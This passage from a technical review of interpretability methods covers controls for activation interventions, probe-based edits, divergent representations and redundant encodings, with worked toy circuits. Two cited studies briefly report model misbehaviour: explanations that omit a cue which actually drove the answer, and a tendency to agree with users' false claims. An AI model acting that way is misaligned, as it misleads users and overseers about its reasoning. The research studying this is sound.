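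Class averages allow a stricter control. A researcher can shuffle the labels across the inputs, compute new averages and repeat the intervention with them. Any effect that remains comes from the procedure rather than the labels. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used shuffled labels to study how language models explain their answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made Llama-3.2-3B choose that option 63.8 percentage points more often, yet its explanations hardly ever mentioned the expert.

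To test whether the explanation still depended on the cue, Eftekharizadeh estimated the direction in which the model's internal vector shifts with the option that the expert names, and deleted it. Eftekharizadeh then measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed as it began to explain its answer. The effect was only 0.28% as large as the effect of changing the cue itself, but it was reliably larger than the effect of deleting random directions. But deleting directions computed from shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, and Eftekharizadeh had decided beforehand that a control must reproduce less than half. Deleting the shuffled directions changed the vector by about as much as deleting the real one, so a difference in size does not explain the result.

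In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, a related intervention did pass the test. It replaced the vector's component along the cue direction with the value that component takes when the expert names another option. But this changed the vector about three times as much as the same operation along shuffled directions, and about twelve times as much as along random ones. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the pass cannot be cleanly attributed to the cue, and recommends reporting how much each intervention changes the vector.

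Shuffled labels can also make a control too strict. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with a user's false claims. The vector was the average difference between paired contrasting examples, and it was added to the residual stream. One control shuffled the labels by randomly reversing the signs of these differences before averaging, and another used random directions. Every vector was scaled to change the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, which matches disturbance more directly than giving the vectors equal length.

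On average, the random directions had 26.5% of the real vector's effect, even though they were almost perpendicular to it. The sign-reversed vectors came much closer to matching its effect. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, which was enough for the real vector to fail the planned test. But a quarter of the 320 had a cosine similarity with the real vector above 0.5, where 1 means the same direction. Those four all had similarities above 0.8, so they were nearly copies of the vector they were supposed to be controls for.

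This happens when the differences within pairs lie mostly along one line. Randomly reversing some of them makes them largely cancel, but the remainder still lies along that line, so scaling it up produces a vector close to the original or its opposite. Using more pairs doesn't fix this. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how closely each control vector aligns with the real one. Alignment could also explain part of Eftekharizadeh's 61% to 76%.

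Without rescaling, the control has the opposite weakness. The two prototypes computed from shuffled labels approach the overall mean as the number of inputs grows, so the difference between them becomes tiny. Adding that difference to a vector would disturb the network far less than adding the difference between the real prototypes. Overwriting a whole vector with a shuffled prototype would have nearly the same effect as overwriting it with the overall mean.

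### Donors that keep the meaning

An activation swap needs a different control, because inserting vectors from any other input can change the output. One option is to use vectors from a second donor that shares only the tested property with the original input. If that property is the meaning of a sentence, the donor can be a paraphrase.

Tanvir and Zhong (2026) used paraphrases this way in *Fisher-IRG*. One original sentence was "A doctor examined the patient in a quiet clinic before prescribing antibiotics." A paraphrase began with the antibiotics and replaced "doctor" with "physician". In a sentence with a changed meaning, a nurse prescribed pain medication. For each original, they looked for 16 directions in which the model's output was much more sensitive around sentences with changed meanings than around paraphrases. They then swapped in either the part of another sentence's vector along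 those directions or the part outside them. The table gives the average change in the output of seven language models, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Donor sentence | Part swapped | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Along the 16 directions | 0.003 |
| Changed meaning | Along the 16 directions | 3.790 |
| Changed meaning | Outside the 16 directions | 2.040 |

The paraphrases had almost no effect, so swapping this part of the vector does not by itself disturb the model. In all 21 combinations of model and sentence group, the changed meanings had more effect through the 16 directions than through all the others combined. But the effect through the other directions was still large, at 2.040, so they also carry much of what distinguishes the sentences.

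A paraphrase's vector may also be closer to the original than the vector of a sentence with a changed meaning, so swapping it in makes a smaller change. Tanvir and Zhong tested this for whole vectors by comparing paraphrases and changed sentences whose vectors were almost equally far from the original. The changed sentence had at least twice the paraphrase's effect on the output in only 24.1% of these pairs in Mistral and 5.8% in Llama 3. Those pairs show that distance alone does not determine the effect.

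Eftekharizadeh's study took internal states from a run in which the model answered a question and inserted them into the run in which it explained its answer. This moved the output by 0.194 when the donor run had the same cue, and by 0.189 when the donor's cue named another option. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting states from another run, regardless of its cue. A researcher who had tried only one donor might have concluded that the explanation depended on the cue.

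### Completeness and selectivity

Even with a good control, a replacement may fail to change the property it targets, or may change other properties too. Canby and colleagues measure these failures separately, using *completeness* for how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property and *selectivity* for how little it changes anything else. They measure both with *validation probes*, which they train on different data from the probes used to design the intervention.

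Let P be the probe's probabilities for the values of a property after the intervention, and P* the probabilities it should give. If the intervention is meant to turn "singular" into "plural", P* gives "plural" a probability of 1, and

completeness = 1 − δ(P, P*)

Here δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the intervention is meant to erase a property with k values, P* gives each value a probability of 1/k. Canby and colleagues then multiply δ by k/(k − 1) so that completeness can still fall to 0. For example, if an attempt to erase number leaves the probe giving "singular" a probability of 0.9, δ is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

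Selectivity is measured with a probe for a property that the intervention should not change. It equals 1 − δ/m, where δ now compares the probe's probabilities before and after the intervention, and m is the largest possible δ. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either score is low. Leaving the vector unchanged would give perfect selectivity but little or no completeness, and so poor reliability.

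Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, which had to choose the verb in sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The target property was the number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", and the property to preserve was the number of the noun nearer the verb, "keys". These properties often agree in ordinary text, so Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on sentences chosen to make them independent. Otherwise, a probe for one noun could have relied on the other. The table shows four of the methods at BERT's last layer, each at its most reliable setting.

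| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the vector to the opposite class along a few directions | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Adjusts the vector until a nonlinear probe reads the opposite class | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Deletes directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers to find their directions, so the difference in completeness comes from how they changed the vectors along those directions. AlterRep, which wrote in the opposite value, worked much better than INLP, which tried to leave no value. One possible reason is that every English noun is singular or plural, so the validation probes were never trained on a vector with neither value and may have misclassified it. Nonlinear methods such as FGSM were more reliable in layers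 1 to 9, and AlterRep was more reliable in layers 10 to 12.

These scores cover only the probed properties. An intervention could preserve the grammatical number of "keys" and still damage information about topic or tense. Overwriting a whole vector with a class prototype would probably score high on completeness and low on selectivity.

Researchers can also check selectivity from the model's behaviour, by including a task that should not change. Kousar and Zia did something similar with a small Mamba language model, which read a random sequence of tokens twice and could predict the second appearance only by copying the first. In every layer, they fixed one input-dependent signal at its average value, either the signal controlling what a Mamba block writes into its running summary or the one controlling what it reads out. In both cases copying accuracy fell from 19.06% to zero, while the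 prediction loss on the first appearance, where copying can't help, stayed close to its original 12.75. This comparison task was undemanding because random tokens are unpredictable, but it could still detect a disturbance, since averaging three signals at once raised the loss to 15.11.

### Testing for a negligible difference

If a statistical test finds no significant difference between the damage from a substitution and the damage from its control, that does not show that the content had no effect. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that the effect may be negligible, or the data may be too few or too noisy to reveal it. In their example of heart rates in two small groups, a standard test finds no significant difference (p = 0.28), but the data cannot rule out a difference of more than 3 beats per minute. Eftekharizadeh accordingly concludes from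 a failed control only that a causal claim is "not established".

An *equivalence test* checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the smallest effect of interest in advance, which sets a lower bound −b and an upper bound +b. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true effect is −b or lower and one of the hypothesis that it is +b or higher. If the tests reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, the effect is negligible by the chosen standard. This is the same as the 90% confidence interval lying entirely between the bounds, since the interval leaves out 5% on each side.

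Kousar and Zia set their bounds at ±0.10 percentage points after a pilot with one shuffle per block but before the main runs. They judged smaller effects negligible because results from different shuffles of the same block typically spanned 0.17 points. The interval for MambaVision-T, from −0.044 to +0.016, lies well inside the bounds, so its average content effect counts as negligible under this test.

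The same data do not establish equivalence for every block. One attention block had a content effect of −0.036 points, with a 95% interval from −0.161 to +0.089. The interval includes zero, so the effect is not statistically significant. But the interval also extends below −0.10, so an effect large enough to matter remains possible.

Effects of opposite sign can also cancel out in an average. The content effects of individual blocks in Swin-T ranged from −1.25 to +1.01 points, but their average was +0.07. The average's 90% interval, from +0.02 to +0.12, barely crossed the upper bound. The bounds can be loose as well. In MambaVision-T, 0.10 points is nearly a third of the average damage from replacing one block, so the average content effect could pass the test and still account for a substantial part of that damage.

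## Replacements the network would never produce itself

Spoofing, described earlier, can involve a vector that the network never computes from any input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examine whether such vectors mislead researchers. Applied to averages, the objection runs as follows:

1. An average of natural vectors, meaning vectors that the network produces on ordinary inputs, need not be a natural vector.
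2. A network can respond to an unnatural vector through units that stay silent on ordinary inputs.
3. A change in the output may therefore come from a mechanism that the network does not normally use.

An unchanged output can mislead too, because the normal mechanism may fail to respond to an unnatural vector.

### Where averages fall

In the earlier squared example, z was always +1 or −1, so its mean of 0 never occurred. An average is guaranteed to lie inside the natural region only if that region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

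Even in a convex region, the average can be far from every natural vector. Suppose a head outputs 64 independent, normally distributed numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical output is about √64 = 8 from the average, and fewer than one in a hundred are closer than 6. Two typical outputs are about 11 apart. Replacing one output with another chosen at random therefore moves the vector farther than mean ablation does, but to a place where natural vectors occur.

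Replacing only part of a vector can also create an unnatural combination. Suppose the natural vectors fill a disc of radius r around (0, 0). Taking the first number from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that a convex region avoids this problem only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In the disc, replacing the first number with its mean of 0 keeps the vector inside it. But if the two numbers in every natural vector are equal, the same replacement turns (3, 3) into (0, 3), which never occurs naturally.

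Grant and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice with three interventions on language models. They repeated Feng and Steinhardt's experiment with average differences in Llama-3-8B, rebuilt vectors from learned features, and swapped values along learned directions. They compared edited and natural vectors using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that one set of vectors must move to match another. In all three cases, the edited vectors were farther from a natural sample than a second natural sample was.

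This supports the claim that interventions often produce unnatural vectors, although none of the three overwrote a whole vector with an average. But it does not show that the interventions worked through abnormal mechanisms. Feng and Steinhardt's edits produced the predicted answers, and Grant and colleagues do not treat divergence alone as a reason to reject a result.

### A circuit with a silent unit

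Grant and colleagues built a small circuit to show how an abnormal mechanism can produce the expected answer. It takes a vector of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three hidden units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units. A positive score means class A, and a score of 0 means class B. The first four rows of the table below show the two natural vectors for each class.

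The average of class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average of class B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to a class B vector should make the circuit output A.

| Vector | Numbers | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
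| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, plus difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, plus difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A prototype | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer changes to A in both cases, but in case 1 the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural vectors. A researcher who looked only at the answer would mistake the change for evidence about how the circuit normally recognises class A.

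In case 2, the effect comes through unit 1, which also responds to a natural class A vector. But unit 1 passes its threshold in this case only because h₄ is 0.5, and h₄ is 0 in both natural class A vectors.

The last row follows from Grant and colleagues' weights, though it is not part of their analysis. Overwriting the vector with the class A prototype puts all three units exactly at their thresholds, so the score is 0 and the circuit does not classify the average of class A as class A. A researcher who replaced the vector from a class B input with this prototype would see the answer stay at B, and might wrongly conclude that the circuit does not use the vector to recognise the class. In fact, the score depends only on that vector, and swapping in either natural class A vector would reveal the dependence.

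The class B prototype and the overall mean also score 0, so a test with all three replacements would give B whatever the original input.

Grant and colleagues recommend projecting an edited vector onto the region between natural vectors of the intended class. This removes the activity of unit 3 and returns the answer to B, which they take to confirm that the edit relied on an abnormal mechanism. But both edited vectors project onto the class A prototype, the only point on the line between the two natural class A vectors that scores 0. A mix of 60% case 1 and 40% case 2 scores 0.05, which is still class A. The negative result after projection is therefore misleading, as the positive result before it was. Their other suggestion, to report units that become active only after the intervention, does identify unit 3.

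The circuit proves that both errors are possible. It cannot show how common they are, because its designers chose the weights to produce the silent unit, and the prototype scores exactly 0 only when the two cases count equally.

### Departures that do no harm, and harm that stays hidden

An unnatural vector is often harmless. If the next layer multiplies a vector h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

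W(h + v) = Wh

and nothing that depends on this product changes. Such vectors v form the *null space* of W. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to everything after the edited layer, counting an edit as harmless if it leaves the final output the same for every vector in a chosen set. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 50 has no effect on them, even if 50 never occurs naturally.

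Whether an edit is harmless also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Two changes can cancel in the product Wh, leaving the layer's output the same even though its individual terms have changed. That would not affect a claim about the layer as a whole, but it could invalidate a claim about one of its neurons.

An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context signal c to their circuit:

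- score for A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- score for B = 0.25
- score for C = unit 3 + c − 1

With any of the four natural vectors, C can win only if c is above 1.25. The edited vector from case 1 has 0.5 in unit 3, so C wins whenever c exceeds 0.75. Below that, A and B tie at 0.25, which Grant and colleagues count as A. A researcher who tested the edit only at c = 0.5 would miss that it also makes the network answer C at c = 1. Varied test inputs make such effects easier to find, though no experiment can cover every context.

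### Replacing a value along one direction

Interventions that change only one direction of a vector raise a related problem. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses training to find a direction along which swapping in another input's value makes the model behave as if a chosen property of the input had changed. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that DAS can find a direction the model does not normally use.

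Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. Its hidden vector is (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it *dormant*. The third varies with the input and determines the output.

Suppose a researcher runs a network on an input of 1 and replaces the hidden vector's value along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ with the value from an input of 5. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap works only by turning variation in h₁ into activity in h₂, although the result makes the direction seem to hold the input.

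Mean replacement has the same problem here. If x averages 0, replacing the value along this direction with its mean changes (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Replacing both h₁ and h₂ with their means leaves the output at 1, which correctly shows that the network does not need them.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They trained two directions, each meant to carry the order of the two names, one in the hidden vector of an MLP layer and the other in the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had previously found that this MLP layer contributed little to the task.

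The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden vector have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the trained direction that lay in those dimensions and repeated the swap. For the residual stream, they kept the part that can affect where the main name-copying heads attend. The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model gave the wrong name a higher logit on average.

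| Values swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Along the usable part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The three residual-stream results roughly agree. In the MLP layer, removing the part that cannot reach the output eliminates most of the effect, and swapping the whole vector slightly helps the right name. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore poor evidence that the MLP has learned to carry the order of the names.

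Makelov and colleagues discuss another possible explanation: the MLP might hold two real signals that normally cancel, and the swap might change only one of them. Grant and colleagues give an example with the output h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄, where h₁ and h₂ are always equal and so cancel. Changing only h₂ from 1 to 3 in (1, 1, 1, 1) moves the output from 1 to −1. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is the less likely explanation. They expect to find a misleading direction in every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all those layers held cancelling signals.

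### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural vectors often vary in directions that don't affect the next layer, so a genuine representation can lie partly in those directions. A test that removes this part may then reject a genuine representation.

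Wu and colleagues support this with the copying network. The third number, h₃, plainly carries the signal there, but they calculate that swapping along only its usable part preserves 20% of the effect, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They get this figure by swapping along the usable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), without rescaling it. Its length is about 0.45, and Makelov and colleagues' formula requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling it removes the loss and gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes the test, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would increase the loss.

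However, the correction does not fix the test in this network, because the misleading direction between h₁ and h₂ also gives 5 after rescaling. The network has only one output number, so the usable parts of both directions point the same way. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example, because rotating the coordinates makes the misleading direction look like the real one. In GPT-2, the test did distinguish the MLP direction from the residual-stream direction.

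Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. Swapping along the MLP direction made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that the logit difference can fall by half with almost no change in behaviour, for example when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

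This example does not describe the Mary and John task well, since the average logit difference there is about 3.5. Reducing 3.5 by 46.7% leaves about 1.9 and lowers the odds in favour of the right name from 33:1 to about 6:1. The direction has a substantial effect, but rarely enough to change the answer. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to the same signal, and three effects of this size would change the answer.

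Wu and colleagues' objection to the second experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for instance to make a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only force the one answer it was trained to produce, so it is weak evidence of how the model stores facts. For the Mary and John task, by contrast, Makelov and colleagues had tested the directions on new names and sentence templates.

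Part of the disagreement is about what a successful swap is meant to show. In the copying network, a swap along h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and a swap along the misleading direction gives (3, 2, 1). The natural vector for an input of 5 is (5, 0, 5), so both edited vectors are unnatural, yet all three produce an output of 5. Either swap shows that the hidden vector can control the output, but only the swap along h₃ identifies the number that normally carries the signal. To support a claim about what normally carries the signal, a researcher should compare swapping along the direction with replacing the whole component, as Makelov and colleagues did. They also recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because information from earlier components at the same position cannot bypass it.

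### Vectors that fool a probe

A researcher might instead optimise a vector until a probe detects a different value in it. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, tested such *counterfactual embeddings* on a one-layer transformer that had learned to compute the remainder of a² − b² after division by 113. The network could have subtracted the squares or multiplied (a + b) by (a − b), but several tests indicated that it used the squares. Swaps along directions found with a version of DAS changed a² as intended in 98% of cases and −b² in 99%.

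To create counterfactual embeddings, Lepori and colleagues kept a linear probe fixed and adjusted the network's vector until the probe predicted a new value of a². This worked every time, but when they put the new vector back into the network, it gave the answer implied by the new value only 1% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The result for −b² was the same. A researcher who relied on this test alone would wrongly conclude that the network did not use the squares.

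A second experiment shows that such vectors can also impair the network's performance. Lepori and colleagues trained a transformer on two tasks and optimised vectors to fool nonlinear probes. The vectors again fooled the probes every time, but the network's accuracy on its original answers fell to between 1.8% and 2.5%, and it gave the intended new answers only 1.5% to 3.0% of the time. Even vectors meant to change a variable irrelevant to the task stopped the network from giving the original answer, which should have stayed the same.

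Lepori and colleagues compare these vectors to adversarial examples, which are inputs adjusted to make a classifier fail. The optimisation only had to produce the desired output from the probe, so it could exploit features that the network uses differently or not at all. The probe's response to such a vector is therefore no evidence that the vector carries the new value in a form the network can use.

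### Keeping replacements close to natural vectors

Grant and colleagues propose training DAS to produce more natural vectors. Suppose a swap is meant to give a vector a certain combination of properties. They collect natural vectors with that combination, average them, and penalise the edited vector for differing from the average. For each property, the penalty is

½‖ẑ − z*‖² − ½cos(ẑ, z*)

Here ẑ is the part of the edited vector that should carry the property, and z* is the same part of the average. The first term penalises distance between them, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. DAS minimises this penalty, multiplied by an adjustable weight, together with its usual error in producing the intended answers.

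They tested the penalty on artificial vectors with ten classes, in which two dimensions determined the class and the other 16 were noise. The penalty reduced the earth mover's distance along those two dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007. Swaps produced the intended answer at least 99.7% of the time, with or without the penalty. In an earlier version of the experiment with 64 noise dimensions, the reduction was smaller, from 0.043 to 0.024, and success rates were about 98%.

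More natural vectors also tended to work better on classes left out of the DAS training. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in success on those classes. However, the runs used three training objectives, and other effects of those objectives could explain some of this relationship.

Grant and colleagues also reduced divergence in a language model with 7 billion parameters without reducing the success rate. The existing data rarely contained a natural vector with the required properties, so they had to generate an extra example for each swap. Researchers must also specify the relevant properties in advance, and the method penalises harmless departures along with harmful ones. Grant and colleagues say they have no reliable way to tell the two apart.

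The penalty also pulls vectors towards an average, which can be a poor target. In the artificial data, each class forms a single cloud, so its average along the two relevant dimensions is a typical value. But the four-number circuit assigns the average of class A to class B. An earlier form of the penalty used one natural vector as the target, which avoids this problem but brings in that vector's other details.

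Automatic checks can fail on averages for a similar reason. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score the answers of other models, flags a replacement a if its *Mahalanobis distance* from the component's mean μ is above 2:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

The covariance matrix Σ adjusts the distance D for how much the component's numbers vary and how they are correlated. The mean always has D = 0, so this check can never flag mean ablation. But it would almost always flag a natural output made of 64 normally distributed numbers, which has a typical distance of 8.

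*reward-lens* then labels a flagged replacement "pernicious" if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in scores. But the size of an effect does not show which pathway produced it, and a dormant change may have no immediate effect.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) edited vectors in Google's Gemma 3 to find out where the model forms the confidence it later states. The study compared the edited vectors with natural ones and also used a control position. The edited vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. For pairs of natural vectors, the middle 90% of values ran from 0.997 to 1.000 for cosine similarity and from 0.90 to 1.11 for the ratio of lengths. The edited vectors' lengths were therefore ordinary, but a cosine similarity just above 0.99 would still be unusual.

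The control edits, made at the next token position, are more informative. They moved the vectors about as far from their natural values but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence, which is good evidence that a general disturbance does not explain the results. The control does not rule out a silent pathway that starts only at the first position, because later layers may use the two positions differently.

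## Copies of the same information inside one vector

When an experimenter changes only part of a vector, the rest may still hold the information that the change was meant to remove. The network then produces its usual output, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the network doesn't use the information.

### A vector with two copies

*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a vector that contains the same information twice, z = [c, c]. The network uses the first copy, but a probe has learned to use the second, so changing the copy that the probe uses does not change the network's output.

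For example, suppose c is +1 in class A and −1 in class B, and a third number, t, represents unrelated content and averages 0 in both classes. The network computes the score s = 2z₁ + z₃, and the probe reads z₂. The table shows a class A input with t = 0.5.

| Change | Resulting vector | Probe's reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 0.5) | A | 2.5 |
| Second number set to its mean | (1, 0, 0.5) | Neither | 2.5 |
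| Second number set to its class B average | (1, −1, 0.5) | B | 2.5 |
| Difference between class averages added | (−1, −1, 0.5) | B | −1.5 |
| Whole vector set to the overall mean | (0, 0, 0) | Neither | 0 |
| Whole vector set to the class B prototype | (−1, −1, 0) | B | −2 |

Changing only the second number has no effect on the score, although the network depends heavily on c. The difference between the class averages is (−2, −2, 0), so adding it changes both copies of c and leaves t alone. This method changes every copy whose average differs between the classes, whether or not a probe relies on that copy. Replacing the whole vector with the overall mean also removes both copies, but it removes t too, which accounts for 0.5 of the 2.5 drop in the score.

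A probe often gives more weight to one copy than to another. Suppose both copies are noisy, and the noise in the first has nine times the variance of the noise in the second. The best linear probe then gives the copies weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Moving the vector along those weights until the probe's output goes from +1 to −1 changes the first two numbers from (1, 1) to about (0.76, −1.20). The probe's output now indicates B, but the score has only fallen from 2.5 to 2.0. This could partly explain why Marks and Tegmark's class averages moved a model's answers further than directions from logistic regression did.

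### Sentence structure in a question-answering model

The two-copy example was meant to explain a null result. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) had tested whether two versions of BERT use the grammatical structure of a sentence. They used ambiguous sentences such as "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", and asked who was desperate. The answer is both groups or only the men, depending on the structure.

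They trained one kind of probe to predict how many links separate two words in the sentence's grammatical tree, and another to predict how deep each word sits in the tree. They then used the probes to make counterfactual embeddings for each structure. Lepori and colleagues later found that this kind of edited vector could fool a probe without having the intended effect on the network.

When Tucker, Qian and Levy used the distance probes to edit vectors in the version of BERT trained to fill in missing words, the predictions shifted as expected, for example from "was" towards "were". In the version trained to answer questions, the layer they edited mattered more than the structure they edited in, even though they could recover the intended structure from the edited vectors using the probes. They took this as a sign, though not proof, that the question-answering model did not use the structure.

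In their 2022 study, Tucker and colleagues first checked whether BERT stores this information redundantly. They split each 768-number vector from the fourth layer into halves and estimated the *mutual information* between each half and a word's depth in the tree. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The figures are in nats, where 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

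| Model | First half | Second half | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in missing words | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Answers questions | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Judges whether one sentence follows from another | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

In the question-answering model, the second half of the vector held as much information about depth as the whole vector. If the two halves held different information, the whole would hold clearly more than either. The estimates come from a trained neural network and are rough, but the gap between the estimate for the whole vector, 2.8, and the sum for the halves, 5.5, is far larger than the variation between runs, which was under 0.2.

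A single signal spread evenly over all 768 numbers would also be readable from either half, so the test doesn't show that BERT keeps two separate copies. Either way, a probe can rely on some of the numbers while the network relies on others.

Tucker and colleagues addressed this problem with a *dropout probe*. During training, they masked a new random selection of the probe's inputs for each batch by setting them to zero. If each input has a 50% chance of being masked, a probe that reads one of two copies loses the signal half the time, while a probe that reads both loses it a quarter of the time. Training therefore pushes the probe to use every copy. They turned masking off when they used the probe to edit vectors.

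With these probes, the question-answering model responded to structure. Each prompt in one set of 256 had a sentence like "I saw the men and the women were tall", followed by a question asking who was tall. Tucker and colleagues measured the probability that the answer would begin with the first group. At layer 2, choosing one structure over the other shifted the model's predictions by at most 2% with ordinary distance probes, but by about 20% with probes trained with half their inputs masked. The effects were smaller on two other kinds of ambiguous sentence, but depth probes trained with any amount of masking still had larger effects than those trained with none.

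General damage is unlikely to explain the result, because the measure compares edits towards two different structures, and damage unrelated to structure would affect both alike. The dropout probes were also not better at reading structure, since masking made their predictions less accurate.

Redundancy may not fully explain the earlier null result. The 2022 study used a different question-answering model and trained its probes for up to 100 passes through the data instead of 30. Even without masking, its distance probes had a small effect, which shrank when training stopped at 30 passes.

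Even edits made with dropout probes barely changed the outputs of two further models, which were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Both models predicted "entailment" for every ambiguous prompt, and no edit moved more than 1% of the probability. However, if the models were very confident, a sizeable change in their logits could have produced a shift that small.

Tucker and colleagues also used the probes to improve the question-answering model's answers. In sentences such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green", the verb shows whether the keys or the cabinet was green. Editing the correct structure into layer 4 raised the model's score, and edits made with dropout probes typically raised it more. Random damage rarely improves answers, so this is good evidence that the model can use the structure. But the researchers supplied the correct structure,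 so the improvement doesn't show how much the model relies on structure it computes itself.

### Deleting a property in rounds

The removal method behind amnesic probing, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), also deals with copies, because it trains a new probe after each deletion. In the two-copy example, the first round deletes the second number, so the next probe has to use the first. Elazar and colleagues continued until a new linear classifier did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. A linear probe can no longer predict the input's class from the resulting class-neutral vector, but the vector keeps the information that the deletions didn't remove, unlike an overall mean, which is the same for every input.

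They applied the method to BERT's last layer, where each vector also has 768 numbers, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before any deletion, accuracy was about 94%.

| Property | Directions deleted | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy after deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| Named entity type | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
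| Part of speech, 12 labels | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |

A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word started a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing, but deleting that information didn't hurt BERT's performance. BERT apparently doesn't need it in linear form at this point in the network. The result for parts of speech with 12 labels is good evidence that BERT uses that information, because deleting random directions did much less damage. For grammatical relations, the deletion left only 30 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting random directions did nearly as much damage. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' repetition of that test, described earlier, had the same problem.

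INLP can also leave information behind. When Elazar and colleagues used it to delete part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers recovered most of that information, with accuracy only 6 to 13 percentage points below normal. Later layers could have rebuilt it from traces that linear classifiers cannot detect, or from the vectors of BERT's special tokens, which the researchers did not edit.

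### Making the class averages equal

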